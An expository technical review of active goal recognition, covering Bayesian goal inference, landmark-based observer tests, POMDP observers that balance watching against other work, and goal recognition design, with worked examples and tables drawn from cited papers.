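# Active goal recognition and asking questions to narrow down a large space of goals

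## What is goal recognition, and what changes when the observer can act?

Goal recognition is the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent pursuing the goal is called the actor, and the agent inferring it is called the observer. Either can be a person, a robot or a piece of software. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) describes an early example, a 1983 help system called WIZARD that watched people type commands on a VAX computer. If someone copied a file and then deleted the original, WIZARD inferred that the person wanted to rename it and pointed out the shorter way.

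Most work on goal recognition assumes an observer that only watches. In active goal recognition, the observer can also act to find out the actor's goal, by moving to a better viewpoint, changing the actor's surroundings, or asking. An assistant faces much the same problem when it has to decide whether to ask what a vague request means.

In the standard problem, the observer knows the domain (the possible states of the world, the available actions and their costs), a finite set of candidate goals, and a sequence of observed actions, usually with gaps. Each candidate is a goal hypothesis, and the set is the goal space. The observer returns either the goals that explain the actions or a probability for each goal. This formulation goes back to Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), which used the older name "plan recognition". *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through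 Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) still uses this formulation, including the assumption that exactly one goal in the set is the true one. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the output as a ranking or a probability distribution over the candidates.

### Elimination and Bayesian updating

The 2009 method eliminates goals by assuming that the actor is perfectly rational and always follows an optimal plan. It keeps a goal only if some optimal plan for that goal contains the observed actions in the right order. A planning program can check this by comparing the best plan for reaching the goal with the best plan that also includes the observed actions in that order. If the two plans are equally good, the method keeps the goal.

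In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes 14 moves from the starting position. After three observed moves, only "tray" can still be finished in 14 moves total, so the other two are ruled out. In tests with about 20 candidate words, observing a tenth of the actor's moves left 10.3 words possible on average, observing half left 2.1, and even observing the complete plan left 1.2.

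Elimination doesn't weight the goals that remain, and it rules out the true goal if the actor takes even one wasteful step. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner describe an actor who takes a slightly roundabout path across a grid toward one of six goals. The path doesn't fit an optimal plan for any of the goals, so the earlier method would eliminate all six.

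Their replacement uses Bayes' rule. The observer holds a belief b, a probability distribution over the goal hypotheses, and revises it after each observation o:

b(g | o) ∝ b(g) P(o | g)

In words: multiply the old belief in goal g by the probability of seeing o if g were the goal, do this for every goal, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. The hard part is the likelihood, P(o | g). Ramírez and Geffner get it from a cost difference Δ, the cheapest cost of reaching g with the observed actions minus the cheapest cost of reaching g without them:

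P(o | g) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

The constant β sets how strongly the actor prefers cheap plans.

In an example adapted from the same paper, an actor on a grid moves up, down, left or right, and each step has a cost of 1. Goal M lies straight above the start, L above and to the left, and R above and to the right. The three goals are equally likely beforehand, and β is 1. The actor's first step is up. A plan for M that avoids this step has to leave the column and come back, which takes 2 extra steps, so Δ = −2 and the likelihood is 0.88. Plans for L and R can start sideways without any extra steps, so Δ = 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. The table also gives the result for a first step to the left.

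| Goal | Belief at start | Likelihood of step up | Belief after step up | Likelihood of step left | Belief after step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| M | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| R | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Elimination would have kept all three goals after the step up and only L after the step left. The Bayesian figures are less precise than they look because the model compares only one optimal plan on each side and ignores how many plans are equally good.

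Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. It is defined as H(b) = −Σ b(g) log₂ b(g), summed over all goals, and is measured in bits. A belief that is certain of one goal has an entropy of zero. A belief spread evenly over n goals has an entropy of log₂ n, so two equally likely goals give 1 bit, four give 2, and ruling out half of a set of equally likely goals removes exactly 1 bit. In the grid example, the belief starts at 1.58 bits. The step up brings it to 1.53 and the step left to 1.23, so the step left is far more informative. The expected information gain of an observation or an answer is the average reduction in entropy it is expected to bring. Entropy measures only the spread of a belief, so a confident but wrong belief also has low entropy. The value of information is a separate quantity because some uncertainty doesn't affect any decision.

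### Where watching is not enough

Suppose the actor in the grid example is heading for L but goes up first. The observer's belief then moves toward M, and further steps up the same column don't correct it. Plans for different goals often share their early steps like this. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, give the example of a pedestrian halfway through a real intersection with four exits, whose path and heading still fit two of them. They argue that a sound observer has to treat both exits as possible, and that many existing recognizers settle on one too early and end up confidently wrong. That is good advice about what to believe, but it doesn't help the observer identify the goal any sooner. On the roundabout grid walk from 2010, the true goal stood out as the most likely one only after the eleventh step.

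The actor may also be out of sight. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Shvo and McIlraith (2020) simulated a sensor failure in three test domains, cutting off the observations while several goals still fit. The passive observer's list of candidates stopped changing, while an observer that could plan its own inspections eventually identified the true goal. The result is unsurprising, as they say, and it comes from simulations with error-free observations and perfectly efficient actors. But it isolates a case where better inference cannot help, because the passive observer has no new observations to tell the remaining goals apart.

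An observer can treat the absence of an action as evidence only if it would have seen the action. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) gives the example of someone on a space station who opens an access panel and starts a generator. Both steps serve two goals, more electrical power and more oxygen. As time passes and the person does not start the oxygen generator, power becomes the better explanation. An observer whose camera has failed can't reason this way, because the person may have started the oxygen generator unseen.

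In other cases, the evidence would come too late to act on. Shvo and McIlraith use a scenario in which a fugitive is leaving a city by plane, train or bus and the police can set up only one blockade. If the police wait until the routes diverge, they will know where the fugitive is going but may no longer be able to stop the escape. If they guess early, they will probably block the wrong road.

### Looking, changing the situation, asking

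*Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) describes a household robot that has to clean the bathroom, fetch food from the kitchen, and open whichever of two doors a person is about to leave through. The robot can see the person only when the two are in line of sight, so watching means staying near the person, which takes time away from the chores.

The robot in their example can choose when to look by planning its route to pass the living room just as the person's path starts to favor one door. One can also imagine it changing the situation, say by moving a table onto the stretch of floor that both paths share, so that the person has to turn left or right sooner. Or it could ask, "Which door are you going to use?"

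All three are ways of getting observations that depend on the goal. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, illustrate this with an observer that may place a single monitor on a map with two possible goals. If the monitor is on the stretch shared by both routes, it will almost certainly detect the actor, but the observer will learn almost nothing about the goal. If it is on a cell that only one route crosses, detecting the actor is strong evidence for that route's goal, and not detecting the actor is evidence for the other. The table in the living room creates a fork where there was none. A question doesn't need a fork, and it can reveal differences that the person's movements would not show for hours.

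An observer who changes the situation risks deciding the outcome for the actor instead of finding out which goal the actor is pursuing. Shvo and McIlraith give the example of police who could become certain of a fugitive's destination by seizing a helicopter and flying the fugitive to the airport. This wouldn't count as recognizing the fugitive's goal, because the police would have chosen the destination.

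### The keyhole assumption

Most goal recognition research makes the keyhole assumption, which is that the actor is unaware of the observer, or at least behaves no differently for being watched. Goldman and colleagues credit the term to Cohen, Perrault and Allen, who contrasted keyhole recognition with intended recognition in 1981. In intended recognition, the actor cooperates and tries to make its purpose clear. In a third case, the actor tries to mislead the observer. Masters and Vered surveyed the field's assumptions in *What's the Context?* (2021) and found that keyhole recognition is the default when a paper doesn't specify the type.

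The likelihood P(o | g) describes what an actor with goal g would do. If we assume the actor ignores the observer, the observer can calculate this likelihood from the domain alone, without modeling how its own presence affects the actor's plans.

An observer can look around without breaking the assumption. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the observer moves around a grid while the actor carries on regardless. Some versions of the assumption are stricter, such as Anschel and Keren's, which also requires that the observer take no action to influence the actor or the environment. Changing the situation is an in-between case. The person in the living room may not know why the table is there, but it still changes their path, so the robot has to recalculate its likelihoods for the rearranged room.

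A question always breaks the assumption, because the actor must notice it for it to work and would not have given the answer if the observer had not been there. So the observer needs a new kind of likelihood, the probability that a person with goal g would give this answer to this question. A route planner can't supply that probability, because it depends on whether the person understood the question, knows what they want, and is willing to tell the truth, which the fugitive presumably is not.

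Recognizing a cooperative speaker's goal is mostly easier than keyhole recognition. As Blaylock points out, people who want to be understood phrase things so that the listener can recognize their intentions, and dialogue systems rely mainly on this. But the same words can still serve different goals. Blaylock gives the example of someone asking a robot, "Do you have a watch?" A person with a bare wrist wants to know the time. Someone arguing with a friend about what kind of watches robots wear wants to know the brand. Someone trapped in a burning room with a roll of duct tape and a pencil wants the watch itself, for parts.

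### The principal, and goals that nobody can list

When the observer is an assistant, it usually has to infer the goal of its principal, the person it acts for and who has to answer its questions and deal with its mistakes. The person in the living room is the robot's principal, but the fugitive is not the principal of the police. A principal normally wants the assistant to get the goal right and so has reason to answer honestly, but every question takes up the principal's time. The principal is often also the actor, but someone who types a request and walks away gives the assistant only the words and no behavior to watch.

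In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) study this relationship as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant receive the same reward but only the person knows at the start what earns it. The person builds a house in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without having seen the design. The pair gains a point for each correct action and loses a point for each incorrect one. In one episode, the assistant built the walls too tall. It inferred the right height only after the person corrected it by breaking one of the excess blocks, and it then removed the rest.

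The goal spaces in the earlier examples held three words or six places on a grid. Previous assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while the house-building game has more than 10^400. A house combines many choices, one type of block at each of 1,100 locations, and the number of combinations multiplies with every choice. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible goals, and twenty make more than a million, because each feature doubles the count. Requests in ordinary language have an open-ended goal space, meaning that no list of the goals could ever be complete. Every word is a choice, and the speaker can always add another condition ("but not before Friday").

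Goal spaces this large rule out the methods described above, at least in their plain form. The 2010 recognizer solves two planning problems for every candidate goal. With 20 candidate words and a planner that guarantees optimal plans, Ramírez and Geffner report averages of roughly 20 to 35 minutes per case. Faster computers don't help much with 10^400 candidates. Asking about the features one at a time doesn't help much either. If all those houses were equally likely, the belief would have an entropy of more than 1,300 bits. A yes-or-no answer removes at most 1 bit on average, so the principal would have to answer more than 1,300 questions on average to identify the right house.

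But the houses are not equally likely. Walls tend to be straight and roofs tend to match on both sides, so seeing a few blocks helps the assistant predict many others. The assistant can also start before it knows the whole goal. Laidlaw and colleagues note that digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the design, while adding the final decorations takes specific information.

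## How can an observer choose where to look?

When there are only a few candidate goals, the observer can calculate how useful it would be to look somewhere before looking. For each place it could look, it needs the probability of each possible observation under each goal. The monitor example from Zhang and colleagues shows the calculation in its simplest form. The two goals, green and purple, are equally likely, and the monitor triggers if the actor crosses its cell. The probabilities in this table are illustrative and assume that the actor sometimes takes a detour.

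| Monitor's position | Chance of trigger if green | Chance of trigger if purple | Belief in green after trigger | Belief in green after no trigger | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch that both routes cross | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Cell on the green route only | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.62 bits |

The belief starts with an entropy of 1 bit. A monitor on the green route triggers with probability 0.475, which leaves 0.30 bits, and does not trigger with probability 0.525, which leaves 0.45 bits. The weighted average is 0.38 bits, so the observer expects to remove 0.62 bits. On the shared stretch, the two likelihoods are equal, so monitoring there doesn't change the belief. An observer that tried to detect the actor as often as possible would still choose the shared stretch.

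This example has one monitor and one decision. Most observers have to travel to a good viewpoint, can look more than once, and may have other work to do or not know where the actor is. Three formal models, published between 2019 and 2025, cover different parts of this broader problem.

### Tests and landmarks

Shvo and McIlraith treat the choice of where to look as a planning problem. The observer has ordinary actions, such as flying a drone, and sensing actions, which reveal whether some fact is true. A test is a sensing action together with the conditions that must hold before the observer can perform it. To test whether the fugitive is at the zoo, the police need a drone there, so their plan has to include the flight. Later steps can depend on what earlier tests reveal. Planning researchers call this kind of branching plan a contingent or conditional plan.

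A test outcome refutes a goal if no plan for that goal, even an inefficient one, fits everything the observer has seen. If the police learn that every road to the airport is closed, that refutes the goal of reaching the airport. An outcome confirms a goal if at least one optimal plan for it fits those observations. "Confirm" is weaker here than in ordinary speech, since one outcome can confirm several goals at once.

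Some goals remain possible only if the observed agent is following a wasteful plan. Shvo and McIlraith eliminate these goals too, as Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method does. Suppose the drone finds the fugitive at the zoo, which is on an optimal route to the airport but not on any optimal route to the train or bus station. Their method then keeps only the airport, even if the fugitive is really taking a detour to the train station.

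The observer uses landmarks to find a good test quickly. A landmark for a goal is a fact that is true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. If a bridge is the only way across a river, being on the bridge is a landmark for every destination on the far side. Similarly, holding the only key to a room is a landmark for every goal inside it. In *Towards Online Goal Recognition Combining Goal Mirroring and Landmarks*, Vered, Pereira and colleagues (2018) treat landmarks as bottlenecks, and in open space they look for the passages between rooms.

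Shvo and McIlraith's observer counts how many candidate goals have each landmark and tests a landmark with the lowest count. In the police example, being at the library is a landmark for the airport but not for either station, so the planner produces a short plan to send the drone to the library to look for the fugitive. If the fugitive is there, a standard goal recognizer adds the sighting to its observations and drops the two stations.

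The landmark count is only a guide to choosing the test. A place on some but not all of the optimal routes to a goal isn't a landmark for that goal, though the actor might well pass through it. For this reason, Shvo and McIlraith call the resulting inference "weak elimination".

Choosing the lowest count also ignores what the observer learns from a negative result. Suppose there are eight equally likely goals, and the observer can time its look so that an actor is at a landmark if and only if its goal requires it. Checking a landmark that belongs to one goal has a 1 in 8 chance of identifying the actor's goal at once, but its expected information gain is only 0.54 bits. Checking a landmark shared by four goals gives 1 bit whatever the outcome. An observer following the low-count rule would check the first landmark, which makes sense if it has only one look but is inefficient if it has several.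 Shvo and McIlraith point out that an observer with probabilities for the goals could maximize information gain instead.

Planning which tests to run is very hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a suitable observer plan exists is 2-EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time (an exponential of an exponential of the problem's size). Shvo and McIlraith take this result from a theorem in Rintanen (2004), *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*. Rintanen gives two reasons for the difficulty. First, a planner that can't see the full state has to track the set of states it might be in, and there are far more sets than states. For example, five yes-or-no facts make 32 states but more than 4 billion sets of states. Second, the plan has to branch on what the observer sees, which raises the complexity further.

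Shvo and McIlraith keep the problem manageable by planning one test at a time. In their experiments, an off-the-shelf planner produced each observer plan in under three seconds. They warn that planning time could grow sharply on larger problems.

### What the tests gained

The experiments covered seven domains with 15 problems each. A passive observer and an active observer both received the actor's actions one by one, and the active observer could also run tests. Shvo and McIlraith barred the active observer from any action that would bring about or undo a landmark, so that it couldn't interfere with the actor.

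They measured convergence, which is the percentage of observations of the actor still to come when the recognizer settles on the true goal. Convergence is zero if the recognizer never settles on that goal. Higher is better, and 75% would mean the recognizer needed only the first quarter of the observations.

| Domain | What the active observer could check | Average number of goals | Passive convergence | Active convergence |
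|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | Server logs | 15 | 66.3% | 79.4% |
| Grid with locked doors | Whether the actor had taken certain keys | 7.5 | 40.2% | 51.7% |
| Logistics | Warehouse logs and control towers | 10 | 48.3% | 61.4% |
| Fugitive | Locations around the city | 6 | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| Depots | Warehouse logs | 8.5 | 37.8% | 52.4% |
| Dock-worker robots | Warehouse logs | 6.5 | 44.1% | 65.9% |
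| ZenoTravel (air travel) | Control towers | 7.5 | 62.7% | 73.2% |

The active observer converged earlier in every domain, by 5.5 to 21.8 percentage points. The gain was smallest in the fugitive domain, where the passive observer needed only about 15% of the observations. In the grid, most of the benefit came early. After a fifth of the observations, the active observer had 10% of the wrong goals left to rule out, and the passive observer had 80%. With 7.5 candidate goals on average, that is less than one wrong goal for the active observer and about five for the passive one.

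These figures exclude the time the observer spends planning and carrying out its tests. Shvo and McIlraith acknowledge that an active observer won't necessarily be faster once that time is included. For example, a drone that takes ten minutes to reach the library arrives too late if the fugitive passes through after five.

The simulated tests also favored the observer. If the observer tested a landmark of the true goal, the simulation returned yes or no at random, and if it tested any other landmark, the answer was always no. As Shvo and McIlraith describe it, this rule doesn't depend on how far the actor has got. It also means the observer is never misled by finding the actor at a landmark that belongs only to other goals. Because every actor followed an optimal plan, the recognizer could not eliminate the true goal by mistake. Vered and colleagues, whose recognizer produced the figures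 in the table, had found in their own tests that using landmarks to discard goals was less reliable than keeping every goal, since it risks discarding the right one.

The experiments show that extra observations help. But they don't include a comparison with an observer that tests landmarks at random, so they provide little evidence of how much of the gain comes from choosing the right test.

### When looking takes time from other work

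The household robot in Amato and Baisero's example has chores, and watching the person takes time away from them. They model its problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting step by step when the true state is hidden. The agent holds a belief over the possible states. Each action brings a reward or a penalty, may change the state, and produces an observation that the agent uses to update its belief. The solution is a policy, which gives an action for every belief.

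In Amato and Baisero's POMDP, the state has three parts: the observer's own state, the actor's state, and the actor's goal. The observer always knows the first part. It sees the actor's position only if it chooses to look or happens to have a line of sight, and it never sees the goal directly. Its actions are of three kinds, each with its own costs:

- Task actions do the observer's own work.
- Observation actions look at the actor.
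- Decision actions commit to a goal, for example by opening a door for the actor.

Since all the penalties are in the same units, the model doesn't need a separate rule for when to look. Under the best policy, the observer looks when the expected improvement in its later decisions, called the value of information, is greater than the penalty for looking.

Amato and Baisero tested the model in two simulated domains. In the first, an actor in a corridor with 21 doors walks to one of them and waits for the observer to open it remotely. At each step, the observer can earn 10 points by working, lose 2 points to see where the actor is, or open a door. It gains 100 points for opening the correct door with the actor in front of it and loses 100 for opening a door otherwise. Looking therefore leaves the observer 12 points worse off than working for that step.

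Looking early is a poor use of those 12 points. If the actor starts in the middle and all 21 doors are equally likely, the observer's belief starts with 4.39 bits of entropy. A look after one step shows only whether the actor went left, went right or stayed put, which provides about 1.2 bits. A look after ten steps finds the actor at its door, which removes all 4.39 bits and makes the early look redundant. But if the observer always waits ten steps, an actor whose door is close to the middle stands at it for most of that time.

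Under the best policy, the observer works for the first few steps and then looks. If the actor has stopped, the observer opens the door. Otherwise, it goes back to work and looks again a few steps later. A single look is enough to tell whether the actor has stopped, because an actor still walking would have moved one position per step.

In the second domain, a person in a room visits four task stations and waits for help at the last one, which is the hidden goal. The observer earns 5 points per step at a work station that has no view of the person's stations, and loses 1 point for each move. Helping at the right station at the right time earns 100 points, and any other attempt to help loses 100. The observer has to walk to where it can see, because there is no separate action for looking. The best policy is to work until the person is probably close to finishing, then go and find them.

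Amato and Baisero compared the best policy with three variants over 1,000 simulated episodes each. The table gives the average scores.

| Observer | Corridor | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Always sees the actor, at no cost | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Works, and pays to look | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Works and ignores the actor | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Watches and helps but does no work | 68.1 | 53.3 |

The rows are in the expected order, because an optimal policy can't do worse than one restricted to half of the job, or better than one that gets its information for free. With a few well-timed looks, the observer still earned 92% of the free-information score in the corridor and 98% in the room. In the room, it helped the person at steps 13 to 16, depending on the station, while the observer with free information did so at steps 12 to 14.

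The entropy of the observer's belief fell more slowly under the best policy than with free information, but it had fallen as far by the time the observer had to act. An observer that tried to reduce entropy as fast as possible would have lost points by looking too early and too often.

When the observer looks depends on the rewards, which Amato and Baisero set by hand. If work earned 1 point per step instead of 10, the observer would give up less reward by looking and could do so much more often. Zhang and colleagues object that setting such rewards takes a lot of knowledge about the domain. Amato and Baisero suggest checking the rewards by comparing the best policy with the restricted ones. If the best policy scores about the same as an observer that ignores the actor, the rewards may be so unbalanced that recognizing the goal hardly matters.

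Size is a more serious limitation. The number of states is the number of observer states times actor states times goals, so it grows quickly. The room has 6,084 states, and the solver, which works out a policy in advance, could not handle much larger versions. Amato and Baisero expected better results from online methods, which plan only the next action, carry it out, and then replan from the updated belief.

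### Keeping track of an actor who is out of sight

Zhang and colleagues built an observer of this online kind. It has no other work, and its only aim is to identify the goal early and with confidence. It often can't see the actor, so it holds a joint belief, which gives a probability to every combination of actor position s and goal g. At each step, it first predicts where an actor with each goal would have moved. It then multiplies each probability by the likelihood of its latest observation o, given its own position u, and rescales:

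jₜ(s, g) ∝ P(oₜ | s, uₜ) Σ P(s | s′, g) jₜ₋₁(s′, g)

The sum runs over the actor's possible previous positions s′. Adding up the joint belief over all positions gives the ordinary belief b(g).

A small example shows why the position matters. An actor stands at a junction, and its goal is equally likely to be down the left or right corridor. At each step it moves on with probability 0.8 and otherwise hesitates. One step later, the observer looks down the left corridor and sees nobody.

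| Actor's position and goal | Predicted probability | Probability after seeing nobody on the left |
|---|---|---|
| In left corridor, left goal | 0.40 | 0 |
| At junction, left goal | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| At junction, right goal | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| In right corridor, right goal | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The observer's belief in the right goal rises from 0.50 to 0.83 although it hasn't seen the actor. The empty corridor is evidence about where the actor is, and this is evidence about the goal only because actors with different goals tend to be in different places. A recognizer that updates only when it sees the actor would stay at 0.50.

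Zhang and colleagues tested how much this helps by recording what four different observers saw and running two inference methods on the same recordings, the joint belief and a passive method that treated "not seen" as missing data. The joint belief converged earlier for every observer in every setting, which they attribute mainly to the evidence from not seeing the actor. However, the two methods also used different models of how the actor moves, which may explain some of the difference.

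The joint belief also gives the observer a way to score its own progress. Ideally it would maximize its belief in the true goal, but it doesn't know which goal that is. Zhang and colleagues have it maximize what it expects that belief to be, by its own lights. The true goal is g with probability b(g), and in that case the belief in the true goal is also b(g), so the expected value is

R = Σ b(g)²

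With three equally likely goals, R is 0.33. If one goal has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, R is 0.66, and if the observer is certain, R is 1. In the monitor example, placing the monitor on the shared stretch leaves R at 0.50, while placing it on the green route raises the expected R to 0.86, so R and expected information gain lead to the same placement. Like entropy, R doesn't distinguish a confident wrong belief from a confident correct one. The observer collects R at every step, with later steps counting for less, so becoming confident early increases its total.

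Before each move, the observer uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate 100 possible sequences of moves. In each simulation, it draws a goal, a position for the actor and a resulting observation from its current belief, updates the simulated belief, and records the score. Moves that lead to high scores get more of the later simulations, but rarely tried moves get some too. The observer then makes the move with the best average score, takes in a real observation, and starts again. In the experiments, the score also included a term for uncertainty about the actor's position.

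### Why a simple rule beat the search

Zhang and colleagues compared four observers on grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. The actor was heading for one of three candidate goals. It started 3, 5 or 7 cells from the observer on the smaller grid, and 3, 5 or 10 on the larger one. The observer could see a 5 × 5 area in front of it, except where obstacles blocked its view. Each combination of grid size and starting distance had 50 instances. The actor planned its route using hidden penalties for different cells, so its path often looked wasteful to the observer.

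They used a version of convergence that works with probabilities:

CV = (T − τ) / T

Here T is the length of the actor's journey, and τ is the step from which the belief in the true goal stays at 0.5 or above until the end. If that never happens, CV is 0. Suppose the journey takes 20 steps. An observer whose belief in the true goal reaches 0.5 at step 12 and stays there or higher scores 0.40. An observer whose belief reaches 0.5 at step 5, drops below it at step 9 and recovers for good at step 15 scores 0.25.

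| Observer | Small, 3 cells | Small, 5 cells | Small, 7 cells | Large, 3 cells | Large, 5 cells | Large, 10 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Searches for the actor, then follows | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Heads for the actor's most likely position | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Plans with tree search | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

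The first two observers used the passive inference method. The last two used the joint belief and did better in every setting. Of these, tree search did better when the actor started close by, and the greedy rule of heading for the actor's most likely position did better everywhere else. With 50 instances per setting, most of these differences are too small to mean much, except in the hardest setting. There, the greedy rule scored 0.22 and ended with the right goal in 30 instances, while tree search scored 0.12 and did so in 15.

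Zhang and colleagues suggest that the search didn't look far enough ahead. It reached an average depth of only four steps on the large grids, compared with eight on the small ones. The observer learns little until it sees the actor, and an actor 10 cells away is about five moves from coming into view. A four-step search tends to stop just before anything informative happens, so every first move looks about equally good. The greedy rule avoids this problem because it is built on the assumption that getting close to the actor is worthwhile.

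That can't be the whole explanation, because the tree search also did worse than the greedy rule when Zhang and colleagues ran it with a score based on the distance to the actor's most likely position. This score changes with every step, so even a shallow search should have been able to use it.

The greedy rule doesn't work well in general. In the monitor example, it would choose the shared stretch, where the actor is most likely to pass. It works on these grids because an observer who finds the actor can follow it and keep looking until the routes diverge. Zhang and colleagues defend tree search on the grounds that it doesn't require knowing in advance what works in a particular domain.

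### Work from 2026

The joint belief depends on a model of how the actor moves, but people with the same goal can behave differently. One person who wants coffee goes straight to the machine, while another checks their email first. *Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a hidden behavior type to the joint belief, so the observer infers the actor's position, goal and type together.

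They also tried replacing two handwritten parts of the observer with learned ones. To predict the actor's next move, they fine-tuned an unnamed vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, on recorded paths. To choose the observer's moves, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for keeping the actor in view and for reducing entropy.

They tested these versions on 1,535 instances, with three grid sizes and three starting distances. Averaged over the nine combinations, convergence was about 30% for the handwritten observer and 31% for the one with the learned policy. Using all the vision-language model's predictions lowered convergence in every combination, to an average of 26%. When the observer used only the confident predictions and otherwise fell back on a simple distance rule, the average returned to 30%. So learning brought no clear improvement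 on these grids, where a model of the actor is easy to write by hand. It might help more where nobody can write one.

Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, apply a similar idea to a different hidden quantity: whether a system will be safe several steps from now. Their monitor has a fixed budget of sensor queries and schedules them to minimize its uncertainty about that quantity. The budget limits observation, as a penalty on each query would, but doesn't require choosing the size of a penalty.

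All this work relies on the keyhole assumption, that the observer watches people without influencing them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) drops this assumption and has the robot steer people toward places where their next move reveals their goal.

In all three models, the observer is also given a short list of goals that includes the true one. Shvo and McIlraith's domains had between 6 and 15 goals on average, Amato and Baisero's had 21 doors and four stations, and Zhang and colleagues' grids had three goals.

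The calculations in this section rely on the list of goals being short. Shvo and McIlraith's observer needs a set of landmarks for every goal, and the joint belief needs an entry for every combination of goal and actor state. On a 20 × 20 grid where the actor can face four ways, three goals make 4,800 entries. Twenty yes-or-no features would give about a million goals. That would make more than 1.6 billion entries, which the observer would have to update at every step of every simulation.

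## Can an observer change the situation so that the goal shows itself?

The best viewpoint doesn't help while the routes to two goals are the same. An observer that can change the surroundings can make the routes split sooner, either by redesigning the place in advance or by intervening while the actor is on the way. It can also do something that actors with different goals would react to differently.

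### Goal recognition design

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, proposed changing the situation before any actor arrives. In their example, passengers enter an airport and walk to either the domestic or the international gate. The staff can put up barriers to learn early where each passenger is going.

The measure they introduced is worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), the greatest number of steps an optimal actor can take before its goal becomes clear:

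wcd = the length of the longest sequence of actions that begins an optimal plan for at least two goals

Despite the name, lower is better. If wcd is 0, the first step always reveals the goal.

The airport fits on a grid of 5 × 5 cells, with the entrance in the middle of the bottom row and the gates in the two top corners. Each gate is six steps away, four up and two sideways, and 15 shortest paths lead to it. A passenger who turns left can no longer reach the right-hand gate in six steps, so the turn reveals the goal. But a passenger can walk four steps up the middle column before turning, so wcd is 4.

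The table shows what happens if the staff block one step in the middle column. The averages are based on passengers being equally likely to take any remaining shortest path.

| Blocked step | wcd | Shortest paths left to each gate | Average steps before the revealing turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 15 | 1.33 |
| Fourth step up | 3 | 14 | 1.14 |
| Third step up | 2 | 12 | 0.83 |
| Second step up | 1 | 9 | 0.44 |
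| First step up | 0 | 5 | 0 |

With the first step blocked, everyone has to turn left or right at the entrance, and both gates are still six steps away. Keren and colleagues require that no design increase the number of steps needed to reach any goal. Among the designs with the lowest wcd, they choose the one that removes the fewest actions. A design can still remove many of the shortest paths, and this barrier removes 10 of the 15 to each gate.

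On larger problems, listing every path is impractical. Keren and colleagues instead have a planner control two imaginary actors with different goals. The actors get a small discount for each step they take together. The discount is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so the optimal joint plan keeps both actors on optimal paths and separates them as late as possible. The number of shared steps is the wcd for that pair of goals, and the highest value over all pairs is the wcd of the whole problem.

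To reduce the wcd, their faster search tries removing only actions on the paths that currently produce it. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, the search found an improvement in 47% of problems on a grid with locked doors, 21% in plain grid navigation, 14% in logistics and 9% in block stacking. The average reduction was about 3.4 steps in the first three domains and 1 step in block stacking. So in many problems, either there was no free improvement or the search didn't find one in time.

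All this assumes that actors take optimal paths. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) had 200 online workers navigate 6 × 6 grids. A shortest-path model predicted 71% of the moves in their test data, while a neural network trained on other workers' moves predicted 84%. The network may have done better partly by learning workers' habits in choosing between equally short paths.

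They then redesigned 30 grids, with up to 20 changes each, and gave another 200 workers either the original grids or one of three redesigned sets. On the grids designed with the learned model, workers with different goals shared the fewest moves, and a Bayesian recognizer identified their goals more easily. The method limits the number of changes but doesn't require each goal to stay as easy to reach as before.

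Kasumba and colleagues also warn that better models of human behavior could make this kind of research useful for unethical surveillance. But *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) applies the same tools to goal privacy, in which the designer changes the environment to keep goals hidden for longer.

### Intervening while the actor is moving

In *Active Goal Recognition Design*, Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021) describe a toddler running toward a sand pit and a tall slide that lie in the same direction. Her caregiver wants to stop her before she reaches the slide, but stopping her on the way to the sand pit would cause a tantrum. A playground designer could have put a wall between the two areas. Without one, the caregiver can step into the middle of the path, so the child has to go left or right.

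In their model, the observer and the actor take turns. The actor always follows an optimal plan and doesn't anticipate interventions. If an intervention ruins its plan, it switches to another optimal plan. The observer may remove plans, but it has to leave at least one plan at the original cost for every goal the actor could still be pursuing.

The observer also keeps a belief over the goals. For this, it needs the probability that an actor with goal g takes action a next:

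P(a | g) = optimal plans for g that start with a / all optimal plans for g

On the open airport grid, 10 of the 15 shortest paths to each gate start with a step up, so that step has a likelihood of 0.67 for both gates and doesn't change the observer's belief. Unlike the 2010 recognizer, this model accounts for how many plans are equally good.

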